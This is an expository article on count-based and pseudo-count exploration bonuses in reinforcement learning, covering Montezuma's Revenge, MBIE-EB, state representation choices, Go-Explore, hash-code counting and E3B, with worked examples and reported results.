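# Count-Based and Pseudo-Count Exploration Bonuses: How They Fail and What the Designer Has to Choose

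## Why agents are rewarded for visiting rarely seen states

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with a discount factor γ, slightly below one, so that later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

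The agent has no examples of good behavior to learn from, so it has to gather its own data. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent which has seen only a small part of its environment will decide badly for that reason alone. The agent faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because it gives up reward it already knows how to get if it keeps trying new things, but may never find anything better if it only repeats what has worked so far.

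The easiest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Amin and colleagues class random action as undirected exploration because it doesn't use any knowledge of where the agent has already been. Directed exploration uses that knowledge, perhaps most simply through a count-based exploration bonus. The training program counts how often the agent has been in each state and gives extra reward for visiting states with low counts.

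### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game, made the need for such a bonus obvious. The player moves a character through a labyrinth of rooms full of ladders, ropes, monsters and traps, and scores by collecting keys, jewels and other objects. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) describes what the first room requires. The character must go down two ladders, cross a suspended platform, jump over a moving skull and climb another ladder to a key, which earns the game's first points. It must then return almost to where it started and use the key to open one of two doors.

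The score stays at zero until the agent reaches the key. Stepping off a platform or touching the skull on the way kills the agent, as *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, while standing still carries no penalty. The agent therefore cannot tell from the score whether it died on the last ladder or never left the starting ledge.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of getting down the first ladder, down the rope, down the second ladder, over the skull and up the third ladder. If each of these five stages had a one-in-ten chance, the agent would complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts. In the real game, they report that random play earns about one reward in half a million steps. They also study a toy version, a walk along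 a cliff in which one of the two actions at each of N positions sends the walker back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end.

A random agent does find the key once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Training runs are longer than that, but a chance find is of little use if the learning algorithm can't build on it. In *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016), agents trained for 50 million steps, enough for random play to find the key about a hundred times if both papers count steps alike, yet the agent without a bonus still averaged a score of 0. Stronger algorithms can build on chance finds, up to a point. Burda and colleagues put the score that agents reliably reach without special exploration at about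 2,500. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that such agents did not finish the first level even with up to 22 billion frames of play.

The rest of that level is harder than its first room. The level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player would go hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda and colleagues also explain that taking every immediate reward would keep the player from reaching the last room. There are four keys and six doors, and each key can open any door but works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would score immediately.

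The game has no randomness of its own, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. Researchers often guard against this with "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action with a probability of 0.25 at every frame. Salimans and Chen trained an agent to score 74,500 points by starting its episodes from moments in a human demonstration, but its average fell to 10,000 with sticky actions.

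Agents still struggle with Montezuma's Revenge. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count about 70 individual decisions between the start and the first key. None of the four learning agents they compared, including their own, scored above the human reference score.

### From a count to a bonus

Let N(s) be the visit count of a state s, the number of times the agent has been there so far. The classic exploration bonus is

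β/√N(s)

where β is a constant that the designer sets. The training program adds the bonus to the game's own reward and the agent learns from the sum, while the designer judges the finished agent by the game's score alone. On the first visit to a state the bonus is β. By the fourth it has halved, by the hundredth it is a tenth of β, and by the ten-thousandth a hundredth. In the first room, an agent that has used up most of the bonus on the starting ledge would earn more on the rope, and then more on the floor below, long before it touched a key. The designer hopes for a trail of small rewards where the game offers a single distant one.

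The square root comes from statistics. Suppose the agent tries the same action in the same state n times and averages the rewards. The chance errors partly cancel, so the error in the sum grows only as √n, and dividing by n leaves an error in the average that shrinks as 1/√n. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, make this exact with the Hoeffding bound, a standard inequality about averages. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

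√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that margin is 0.27 after 25 tries, 0.14 after 100 and 0.07 after 400. Four times the data halves the uncertainty. Up to a constant factor, then, β/√N is the agent's margin of error.

Strehl and Littman use a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts to explain why an agent should be rewarded for the uncertainty in its estimates. Their method is named after interval estimation, a strategy that puts a confidence interval around each machine's observed average and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper bound. If that interval is narrow, the machine is about as good as any other. If it is wide, the machine may disappoint, but playing it narrows the interval, so the player soon stops choosing it if it is bad. The general principle is called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

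### MBIE-EB and what its guarantee assumes

With slot machines every choice stands alone. In a game, an action also decides where the agent will be next, and the poorly known part may lie many steps away. Strehl and Littman's algorithm for this case is MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. From its experience the agent builds a model of the environment: R̂(s,a), the average reward seen after action a in state s, and T̂(s′|s,a), the share of times that this action led to state s′. It then solves the following equation for all states and actions together:

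Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′) + β/√N(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. N(s,a) counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state. (Later methods for games mostly count states alone; Tang and colleagues tried both and saw no significant gain from counting actions too.) Without the last term, this is the ordinary equation for planning in a known environment. The last term raises the value of rarely tried actions, and the maximum passes that increase back to earlier states. A bonus twenty steps away therefore raises the value of the first step towards it, so the agent plans routes to actions it has rarely tried.

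Strehl and Littman proved a guarantee for this. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With a suitable β, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible at all but a limited number of time steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number grows as

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The core of the proof is a dilemma. At any moment, either the agent's optimistic plan is nearly as good as the agent believes, or following it gives a fair chance of reaching a state and action that the agent has seldom tried. The second case can't go on for ever, because each such visit adds to a count and there are only so many counts to fill.

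As that last step shows, the proof depends heavily on a finite table. It assumes a fixed list of states and actions, an agent that always knows exactly which state it is in, and a model that the agent solves again whenever it changes. Solving the model takes a lot of computation even when the table exists, and Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) identify this as the reason such algorithms aren't used on large problems. The bound is also a very loose worst-case bound. With γ = 0.99, the factor in (1 − γ) alone is 10¹².

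Agents that learn Atari games from the screen usually work without the table or the model. A neural network estimates the values, and a bonus affects the estimates for other states only as fast as the agent plays and trains. Tang and colleagues also note that MBIE-EB initially gives every action the highest value it could have, so the agent favors untried actions from the beginning. In their own method, a state earns its bonus only after the agent has reached it, so the agent must make its first discoveries by undirected exploration. Deep reinforcement learning adopted Strehl and Littman's formula, but their theorem does not carry over.

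### Why the table fails on a screen

In an Atari game, the agent observes screen frames. Salimans and Chen reduced theirs to greyscale pictures of 105 by 80 pixels, but each still contains 8,400 numbers, and a change in any of them makes a new row in a table of exact observations. If the skull moves one pixel to the left while the figure stays at the same place on the ladder, the table treats the frame as a state the agent has never seen. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that visit counts are then almost always zero and can't be used to tell how novel a state is. If nearly every frame is new, nearly every frame gives the same full bonus. The bonus then gives the agent no reason to go one way rather than another, and at most rewards it for staying alive.

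Counting has to generalise, so that a visit to one frame also counts, at least in part, as a visit to similar frames. Two methods for doing this appeared in 2016. Tang and colleagues compute a short hash code from each observation, keep one count for all observations with the same code, and use that count in place of the state count in the original bonus formula. Bellemare and colleagues train a density model, which assigns each frame a probability based on the frames so far, and derive a pseudo-count from how much that probability rises after the model trains on the frame once more.

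With the second repair, the agent of Bellemare and colleagues learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level within 50 million frames. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that no earlier agent had visited more than three rooms without being tailored to the game. Bonuses of this kind do work, which is partly why it is worth knowing how they fail.

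Go-Explore, the algorithm of Ecoffet and colleagues, uses visits to help choose where to start exploring instead of to calculate a reward bonus. It keeps an archive of cells, each a group of similar game states, together with a way to reach each one. Each round, it picks a cell, favoring promising ones such as those it has seldom visited. It returns there without taking random actions, then explores at random and adds any new cells it finds to the archive. The easiest way to return is to reset the emulator to a saved state, which is possible in a game but not in the physical world. A second phase trains a policy to repeat the best routes reliably.

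### Whose curiosity?

Researchers often describe exploration bonuses in psychological terms. Ecoffet and colleagues write of an agent that is "curious about states to the extent that it has not often visited them". Burda and colleagues defend a design decision with a story about Alice, a human player who risks losing the game to see a secret room. Bellemare and colleagues present count-based exploration and intrinsic motivation, the study of curiosity-like rewards, as two aspects of the same thing.

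The construction details sit awkwardly with this. Tang and colleagues warn that the performance of their method will depend strongly on the choice of hash function. Bellemare and colleagues took β = 0.05 from a coarse search over possible values, and Ecoffet and colleagues found the size of their cells by grid search, that is, by trying out combinations. Change one of these settings and different things become new to the agent, or the same things become worth more or less. So is the novelty that the agent pursues really its own, or is it a stand-in that its designer wrote for whatever the designer wanted it to find? An answer has to go through the designer's choices, which come in this order:

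1. What counts as the same state. A rule that is too fine makes everything new, and one that is too coarse hides real discoveries.
2. How to count: with a table of hash codes, or with a density model and its pseudo-counts.
3. How to turn the count into a reward, which includes how fast the bonus falls and how large it is beside the game's own points.
4. How to train on a reward that shrinks as the agent collects it. An agent can use up the bonus on the way to a frontier, the visited states that border on unvisited ones, and then lose that frontier for good (detachment).
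5. How to return to the frontier, when the random actions that serve exploration can also spoil the route (derailment).

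## Choosing what counts as the same state

Before the training program can add to a visit count, it has to determine whether the agent has been in this state before. It does this using the state representation, a rule that keeps some differences between observations and ignores others. A representation is too fine if it keeps too many differences and too coarse if it keeps too few.

### A small maze with a clock and a key

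Imagine a maze of two rooms, each with nine squares. The agent starts beside a locked door in the first room, and the key to that door lies in the opposite corner. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it. At each step the training program adds the bonus

0.05/√(N + 0.01)

The bonus is 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the number of earlier visits to the state. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when N is zero. The first visit earns 0.5, the second about 0.05, and a visit after 100 earlier ones about 0.005.

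Now suppose that the state records the agent's square and a clock that never repeats. The agent has never been on this square at this time before, so N is zero at every step. It earns a bonus of 0.5 per step whether it walks to the key or stands still. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses still to come are always worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so they give the agent no reason to go anywhere. But the agent loses them if the episode ends, so it has a reason to keep the episode going. If the key is worth one point and reaching it carries a 2% risk of ending the episode, the expected loss of bonuses (2% of 50) cancels out the point.

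If the state leaves out the clock, an agent that stands still soon earns almost no bonus. Its first 100 steps on one square earn about 1.4 in total, and each later step earns 0.005 or less. Visiting each of the room's nine squares once earns 4.5.

If the state is only the room number, all nine squares share one count. By the time the agent reaches the key, it has used up most of the bonus for the room, and picking up the key earns no more than any other step. The second room would be new, but it is behind the door.

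The table compares four representations after the agent has made 100 visits to every square of the first room except the one with the key.

| What the state records | Standing still | First step onto the key | First step back with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, key held, clock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square, key held | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Room number | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

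If the bonus counts only squares, it gives the agent little reason to return to the door after picking up the key. By then the agent has visited every square in the room, and it has crossed the ones on the way back many times. If the state also records whether the agent holds the key, every square becomes new again when the agent picks it up, so the agent earns new bonuses on the way to the door. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge has the same layout on a larger scale.

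A training log can show whether the representation is too fine or too coarse. If it is too fine, the number of distinct states grows about as fast as the number of steps and nearly every count is one, so the average bonus stays close to its maximum however long training lasts. The agent then idles or drifts. If the representation is too coarse, the number of distinct states levels off early and the bonus falls towards zero while most of the game is still unseen. The agent also doesn't change its behaviour after an event that should open up new possibilities.

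The number of states can keep growing even when exploration is going well. In Ecoffet and colleagues' successful Go-Explore runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was still finding new cells at a steady rate after 1.2 billion game frames. It helps to also track a measure that doesn't depend on the representation, such as the number of rooms the agent has entered. If the number of states keeps growing but the number of rooms doesn't, the representation is probably too fine.

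### Counters on the screen

Clocks of this kind occur in practice. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports one in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. MiniHack generates a new dungeon for every episode, so a count over the agent's whole lifetime is of limited use. Several methods for such environments instead count how often the agent has seen an observation in the current episode.

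NovelD rewards the agent for moving from a more familiar observation to a less familiar one, but only the first time it meets the new observation in an episode. The NovelD paper presented this condition as a minor addition. When Henaff and colleagues removed the episodic count from NovelD and two similar methods, RIDE and AGAC, all three stopped learning on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

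A MiniHack observation consists of a picture made of symbols, a text message and a list of statistics that includes a time counter. The counter makes every observation new within its episode, so NovelD's condition always holds and has no effect. As expected, standard NovelD failed on MiniHack. Henaff and colleagues expect similar trouble outside games, because a household robot's camera might see a clock, a television or trees moving outside the window.

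Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, dealt with a counter that runs down and starts again. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees frames of 64 by 64 pixels, with a status bar that shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. The paper's agent has no exploration bonus and needs no training, but it depends on recognising states just as much as a count-based method does. It builds a graph with one node for each distinct frame and one arrow for each action it has tried. If the current node has no suitable untried action, the agent takes the shortest known route to a node that has one.

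If the countdown stayed in the frame, the same position would appear as a separate node for each number of remaining steps, so a countdown from 100 could make the graph 100 times larger. The program therefore looks for shapes that are probably status bars, masks them, and identifies the state by a hash code computed from the rest of the frame. Rudakov and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the number of states. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, their complete agent solved 19 levels across six games, while an agent acting at random solved 9. In eight-hour runs, the complete agent solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels. These figures are for the whole method, including its rules for choosing what to click on, so they don't show how much the mask contributed.

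The mask also hides how many steps the agent has left. An agent with two steps left can't reach a distant exit, yet it is at the same node as an agent with fifty. In one of the games, objects that refill the counter appear from the second level on. The method assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. With the counter masked this is no longer quite true, because the same move can lead onwards or, when time runs out, back to the start of the level. Masking still seems a good choice for this benchmark, because a graph that merges a few different situations is useful. If the agent could hardly ever match its position to an existing node, it would have no known routes to follow.

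Because of a programming error, the same agent never marked an action that reset the game as tried, so the action always counted as new. When such an action was the nearest untried one, the agent took it, landed back at the start and set off for it again. In the official evaluation, the agent solved 12 levels of the three private games, against a median of 16 in the later runs by Rudakov and colleagues.

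### Position or message

After removing the clock, the designer still has to decide what to keep. Henaff and colleagues tested several choices with NovelD on 16 MiniHack tasks. One version counted only the agent's position, and another counted only the text message, which might read "the wall is solid rock" or name an object the agent has found. Nine of the tasks mainly required navigating the dungeon, and seven required skills such as using magical objects.

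The position version did very well on the navigation tasks and failed on all seven skill tasks. The message version did well on the skill tasks and poorly on navigation. This makes sense because an agent that keeps entering new squares is likely to find the exit. An agent learning to use an object may get its most informative feedback without moving.

Each version was therefore too coarse for the tasks that suited the other. Likewise, counting squares in the maze is enough if the exit is open but not if it needs a key. Whether a representation is too coarse depends on what the agent has to find, so a designer who picks position or message is guessing what that will be.

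### Go-Explore with two kinds of cell

Go-Explore's exploration phase uses no neural network, so the definition of a cell has an unusually direct effect on what the agent finds. Ecoffet and colleagues ran the algorithm with two definitions, which comes close to an experiment on this choice.

The simpler method converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and keeps only 8 levels of grey. Frames that then look the same belong to the same cell. Each of the 88 pixels averages nearly 400 pixels of the original screen, so a figure that moves slightly or a digit that changes often doesn't change the cell. The method uses no knowledge of the specific game.

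The other definition does use such knowledge. In Montezuma's Revenge, a cell combines the agent's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where the agent found the keys it is holding. In Pitfall, a jungle game with 255 rooms and only 32 positive rewards, a cell combines the position and the room. Small hand-written routines extract these facts from the pixels. For example, searching for pixels with a red value of 228 is enough to find the main character.

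| Exploration phase, 2019 | Shrunken frames | Hand-picked features |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge: rooms found (mean) | 35 | 238 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: runs that solved level 1 | 57% | 100% |
| Montezuma's Revenge: game frames per run | 1.2 billion | 600 million |
| Pitfall: rooms found | 22 | 255 |
| Pitfall: points on the best routes (mean) | 0 | 70,264 |

With the hand-picked features, every run on Montezuma's Revenge solved at least seven levels, in half the playing time. Rooms and levels are a better basis for comparison than points, because in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level with shrunken frames, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect gems indefinitely.

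The runs also differed in how the algorithm chose where to explore next, because Ecoffet and colleagues could use the level and position to guide that choice. In the informed runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm favored cells in the highest level reached so far, and a cell's weight fell by a factor of ten for each level below that. It also favored cells with unexplored neighbours, especially places where the agent had not yet been with more keys. Ecoffet and colleagues set the weights with a separate grid search for each game and each kind of cell. These preferences therefore account for some of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge.

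The comparison is cleaner in Pitfall, which has no levels to favor. The only extra preference in the informed runs was for cells that lacked a neighbour to the left or right. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports that this kind of preference, in a later version of the algorithm, greatly improved the results in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in Pitfall. If the same was true of the 2019 runs, most of the difference between 22 and 255 rooms comes from the cells themselves.

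The shrunken frames were at a disadvantage in Pitfall because Ecoffet and colleagues had chosen their size and number of grey levels for Montezuma's Revenge. The agent found most of its cells within the first 500 million game frames and very few afterwards, which is typical of too coarse a representation. With 16 levels of grey instead of 8, the number of cells kept rising and the agent reached up to 30 rooms, but it still found no reward. This representation was too fine for the hardware. The runs used up the 50 gigabytes of memory on their machines and crashed, the first of them after about 500 million frames.

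Probably no setting of that dial would have been right. Many rooms in Pitfall contain exactly the same objects and hazards. Ecoffet and colleagues show two, each with a blue pool, a swinging vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion. The best route crosses one from left to right and the other from right to left, but the frame gives little indication of which room the agent is in. The program could supply the room number only because it kept track of every change of screen since the start of the game, and because someone had programmed in how the rooms connect, including that an underground passage skips three rooms at a time. The hand-picked features therefore contained information that the frame lacks.

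### Tuning the resolution automatically

The 2021 version of Go-Explore replaces the grid search with a procedure that adjusts the shrunken frames during the run. The program keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recently seen frames. At regular intervals it proposes new values for the width, the height and the number of grey levels, works out how the sampled frames would fall into cells under each proposal, and keeps the values with the highest score. The score is

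O = H / L

Here H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells. If n is the number of cells and pᵢ the share of frames in cell i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

This is the entropy of the distribution divided by the highest value it could have with n cells. H is 1 if all cells hold equally many frames and close to 0 if almost all frames are in one cell. The divisor L is a penalty for missing a target number of cells, T, which is a fixed fraction of the sample:

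L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Suppose the sample holds 10,000 frames and the target is 1,000 cells. A proposal that produces 1,000 equally full cells scores 1. One that gives each frame its own cell still spreads the frames evenly, but L rises to √10 and the score drops to 0.32. If a proposal produces 1,000 cells but one of them holds 90% of the frames, H and the score are both only about 0.15. Ten equally full cells would score 0.71, so the penalty for too few cells is fairly mild as long as the frames are evenly spread.

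Ecoffet and colleagues found a way to avoid both extremes without looking at each game separately. In the exploration phase, the algorithm found routes that outscored the average human player in all 55 Atari games they tried. After training on the best of these routes, the agents averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost exactly the 2019 score with hand-tuned frames. In Pitfall they averaged 6,954, slightly above the average human score, whereas the earlier frames had led to no reward. Other parts of the algorithm had also changed, so the change in tuning may not fully explain the improvement in Pitfall.

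The designer still has to choose T, and with it how many different situations the algorithm should distinguish. The procedure also searches only one family of representations, small greyscale images, so frames that look alike will share a cell even when the situations behind them are very different.

The most questionable assumption is that frames should be spread evenly across cells. Suppose one division of the sample into two cells is based on whether a regularly blinking lamp is on or off, so each cell holds half of the frames. Another is based on whether the agent is holding a key, which it does in only 1% of the frames. The lamp division has an H of 1 and the key division an H of 0.08. L is the same for both, so the lamp division scores about twelve times as high on the objective. Rare events are often the ones an explorer most needs to notice, but this measure gives them little weight.

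The hand-picked features still scored far higher in the 2021 version. With them, the trained agents averaged 102,571 points in Pitfall and more than 1.7 million in Montezuma's Revenge. Automatic tuning can find a workable resolution, but someone who knows the game can specify which differences between states matter.

### Learning which differences the agent controls

E3B, a method by Henaff and colleagues, learns which details of an observation should distinguish one state from another. It trains a neural network to turn each observation s into a list of numbers φ(s) and to predict the agent's action from the lists for two successive observations. Encoding the agent's position improves the prediction, since a shift to the left suggests that the agent moved left. A clock ticks whatever the agent does, so encoding the time doesn't help, and training doesn't encourage it.

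These lists of numbers vary continuously, so E3B can't simply count how often each one occurs. At step t of an episode, it calculates

b = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier steps of the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. C records which directions the earlier lists pointed in, and the bonus is high if the new list points in a direction that has been rare so far. If every state has its own direction, the formula gives 1/(N + λ), which is almost 1/N, where N is the state's visit count in the episode.

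If each state is described by a list of two numbers and λ is 0.1, then after ten visits to the state (1, 0), another visit gives a bonus of 1/10.1, or about 0.1. A visit to (0, 1), which has nothing in common with (1, 0), gives 1/0.1 = 10. A visit to (0.9, 0.1) gives about 0.18, because that state is nearly the same as (1, 0). Sameness is therefore a matter of degree, as it is with a density model.

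E3B received the complete MiniHack observation, including the time counter, and did better over the 16 tasks than any other method in the comparison. It performed well on navigation and skill tasks, using the same settings for both. When Henaff and colleagues replaced the trained network with a fixed random one, the results were much worse, so the formula alone doesn't explain E3B's success.

This method treats as relevant whatever the agent's actions visibly change from one step to the next. In principle, that could also discard too much. Whether the agent holds a key is the same before and after almost every step, so it seldom helps to identify the action, and the network could learn to leave it out. The good results on the skill tasks suggest that such losses are not severe in practice. For some of those tasks, though, Henaff and colleagues had limited the available actions to the ones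 needed, because none of the methods made progress with the full list.

### Differences that no single frame contains

E3B and NovelD are still in use and still have the difficulty that Pitfall exposed. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) points out that both calculate novelty from the current observation, although the true state in a partially observable game also depends on what happened earlier. Even if an agent uses memory to choose its actions, the bonus doesn't use that memory.

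One test game, MysteryPath, has an invisible path across a grid. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent makes progress by learning which squares are safe. In grid games like this, E3B's bonus roughly counts positions within the episode, so it rewards the agent for reaching new squares regardless of what the agent has learned about the path.

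Even so, the bonus helped some agents a lot. When the game rewarded only reaching the goal, the agent with the most successful type of memory network got there in 17% of test episodes without a bonus and 63% with E3B. Going to new squares is a reasonable way to test them, and this agent could remember the results. Agents with two older types of memory network gained only three or four percentage points, and the success rate of an agent with no memory fell from 6% to 0.2%. Apparently, a representation can leave out a crucial fact and still guide exploration, provided the agent tracks that fact in some other way.

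## Counting with hash codes

Shrinking a frame is one way to give similar observations a common count. A hash code also does this, and it works for any list of numbers, whether the list describes a screen, a robot's joints or a piece of text. The method of Tang and colleagues has five steps.

1. Preprocess the observation into a list of D numbers. This step is optional, and the raw pixels will do.
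2. Multiply the list by a matrix with k rows and D columns. The program fills the matrix with random numbers from a bell curve before training and never changes it. The result is k sums.
3. Keep only the sign of each sum. The k signs are the hash code.
4. Add one to the count n stored under that code.
5. Pay a bonus of β/√n.

Steps 2 and 3 are an older technique called SimHash. In the Atari experiments, β was 0.01 and the program processed play in batches of 100,000 steps. It updated all the counts before calculating any bonuses, so if a new code appeared 400 times in one batch, each of those visits received a bonus of β/20.

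### Two situations, one code

In the maze's nine-square room, the locked door is in the bottom-left corner and the key is in the opposite corner. Three numbers describe a corner: −1 or 1 for left or right, −1 or 1 for bottom or top, and 1 or 0 for whether the agent holds the key. The first three rows below form a random matrix for a 3-bit code, and the fourth row is a spare.

| Row of the matrix | At the door, no key (−1, −1, 0) | At the door, with key (−1, −1, 1) | Bottom right, no key (1, −1, 0) |
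|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| (−0.4, 1.1, 0.2) | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (0.6, 0.9, −0.7) | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With three rows, the bottom right corner gets the code + − −, while standing at the door gets − − − with or without the key. If the agent has stood at the door 99 times without the key, its first arrival with the key, the most important event in the room, brings the shared count to 100 and earns a bonus of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The fourth row would have given the two situations at the door different codes.

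Whether a row separates two observations depends on the angle between them. Each row defines a plane through the origin, and the sign records the side on which the observation lies. For two observations at an angle θ, a random row gives different signs with a probability of θ/180°, so the whole codes agree with a probability of

(1 − θ/180°)ᵏ

The two situations at the door are about 35° apart. A three-bit code fails to separate them 52% of the time, while a sixteen-bit code fails only 3% of the time. The code doesn't depend on the length of the observation vector, so doubling every number in an observation never changes its code, however many bits it has.

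### What the code length controls

A longer code separates observations that are closer together, so k sets how fine the state representation is. Tang and colleagues tested five lengths on raw pixels in two other Atari games, Frostbite and Venture. The second column below applies the formula to a pair of frames one degree apart, and the other columns give the average scores after 50 million steps.

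| Code length k | Chance of separating frames 1° apart | Frostbite | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 2,869 | 121 |
| 16 | 9% | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 30% | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 51% | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 76% | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 94% | 1,117 | 306 |

A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, too few to keep meaningfully different situations apart, as Tang and colleagues explain. At 512 bits, the code picked up trivial details of the Frostbite screen, so every state looked new, and the agent scored less than half as much as one without a bonus. In Venture, however, the agent scored best at 512 bits. The experimenters also lowered β as k rose, to keep the average bonus about the same.

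In a further test on Frostbite, the agent and the hash function received the 128 bytes of the game's memory instead of the screen. With β at 0.2, the score rose from 2,489 with 64-bit hash codes to 3,239 with 128-bit codes and 7,849 with 256-bit codes, compared with 397 without a bonus. A good value of k therefore depends on both the game and the form of the observation, and the designer has to find it by trial and error.

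The table of counts can add further collisions. To save computation, the program stored the counts in six arrays of about a million entries each. Each array had its own prime number, and a code's position in the array was the remainder after dividing the code by that prime. The program used the lowest of the six counts. By the formula in the paper, a code that has never occurred has about a 6% chance of a count above zero once the arrays hold a million different codes, and a 74% chance once they hold three million. To a designer, these collisions would look like the effect of a representation that is too coarse. They did no visible harm in Frostbite, where arrays fifteen times as large produced almost the same average bonus.

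### Montezuma's Revenge with four kinds of code

For Montezuma's Revenge, Tang and colleagues tried four kinds of hash code. The first was computed from the raw pixels. The second used BASS, a hand-designed summary for Atari games in general, which divides the screen into 20-by-20-pixel squares, averages each color within a square and rounds the average to one of 20 levels. A neural network learned the third from the frames. The fourth, SmartHash, uses facts from the game's memory: the room number, the agent's position on a grid, whether the deadly beams are on, and the state of the doors, skull and key in the first room.

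| What the policy receives | Source of the hash code | Training steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | No bonus | 50 million | 0 |
| Screen | Raw pixels | 50 million | 0 |
| Screen | BASS | 50 million | 238 |
| Screen | Learned code | 50 million | 75 |
| Game memory | BASS | Not stated | 2,500 |
| Game memory | SmartHash, best grid | 50 million | 3,533 |

The best SmartHash agent reached 6,600 after 1,000 rounds of training. At 100,000 steps per round, that is 100 million steps, although the paper gives 1,000 million.

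In the first four rows, the learning algorithm and the policy's input stay the same. Counting raw pixels added nothing to the score, and counting BASS features added 238 points, so the small gain needed both the counts and the features. The rise from 238 to 2,500 came from letting the policy read the game's memory instead of the screen image, with BASS still supplying the hash features. Tang and colleagues report no run on memory input without a bonus, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 2,500 came from counting. Burda and colleagues later reported about the same score for agents with no special exploration. The score rose further to 3,533 with a better choice of what to count, but the comparison is loose because the length of the BASS run is unknown.

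Counting helps by itself in easier settings. With codes from raw pixels, the score in Freeway rose from 16.5 to 31.6, and scores in Frostbite and Venture also improved. In four simulated control tasks, where the observation is a short list of positions and speeds, the agent without a bonus never reached the goal, while the agent with 32-bit codes reached it in all four. Hand-designed features don't always help. In Solaris, the score fell from 2,758 without a bonus to 1,201 with BASS.

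Scores also depend on the learning algorithm. For comparison, Tang and colleagues list two agents that used the pseudo-count bonus of Bellemare and colleagues. The one that stored its experience and learned from it repeatedly scored 3,439 in Montezuma's Revenge, while the one that didn't reuse old experience scored 142. The hashing agents also discarded their experience after each update, so their low scores are partly due to the learning algorithm.

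Go-Explore supports the same conclusion. Its downscaled frames are about as coarse as BASS features, but it explored much further with them, partly because it ran longer and could return to saved states.

### When the code includes the enemies

SmartHash let researchers change one component of the hash code at a time. A finer grid did not always score higher. At 50 million steps, the score was 1,921 with squares of sixty units, 3,533 with squares of ten and 2,598 with every coordinate distinct.

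Tang and colleagues then added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms. The agent has to avoid these enemies, so their positions are relevant, but the average score after 1,000 rounds was 1,672 with them and 5,661 without them. The agent could collect bonuses by staying at a safe distance while the enemies moved into new positions, and it neglected the other rooms.

When the experimenters replaced the enemy positions with random numbers, the agent scored 3,112, higher than with the real positions. They call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible reason is that the agent can seek out rare combinations of its own position and an enemy's, but can't make a rare random number appear. If so, counting accurate but irrelevant information would be worse than counting noise.

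### Why learning the code leaves the choice in place

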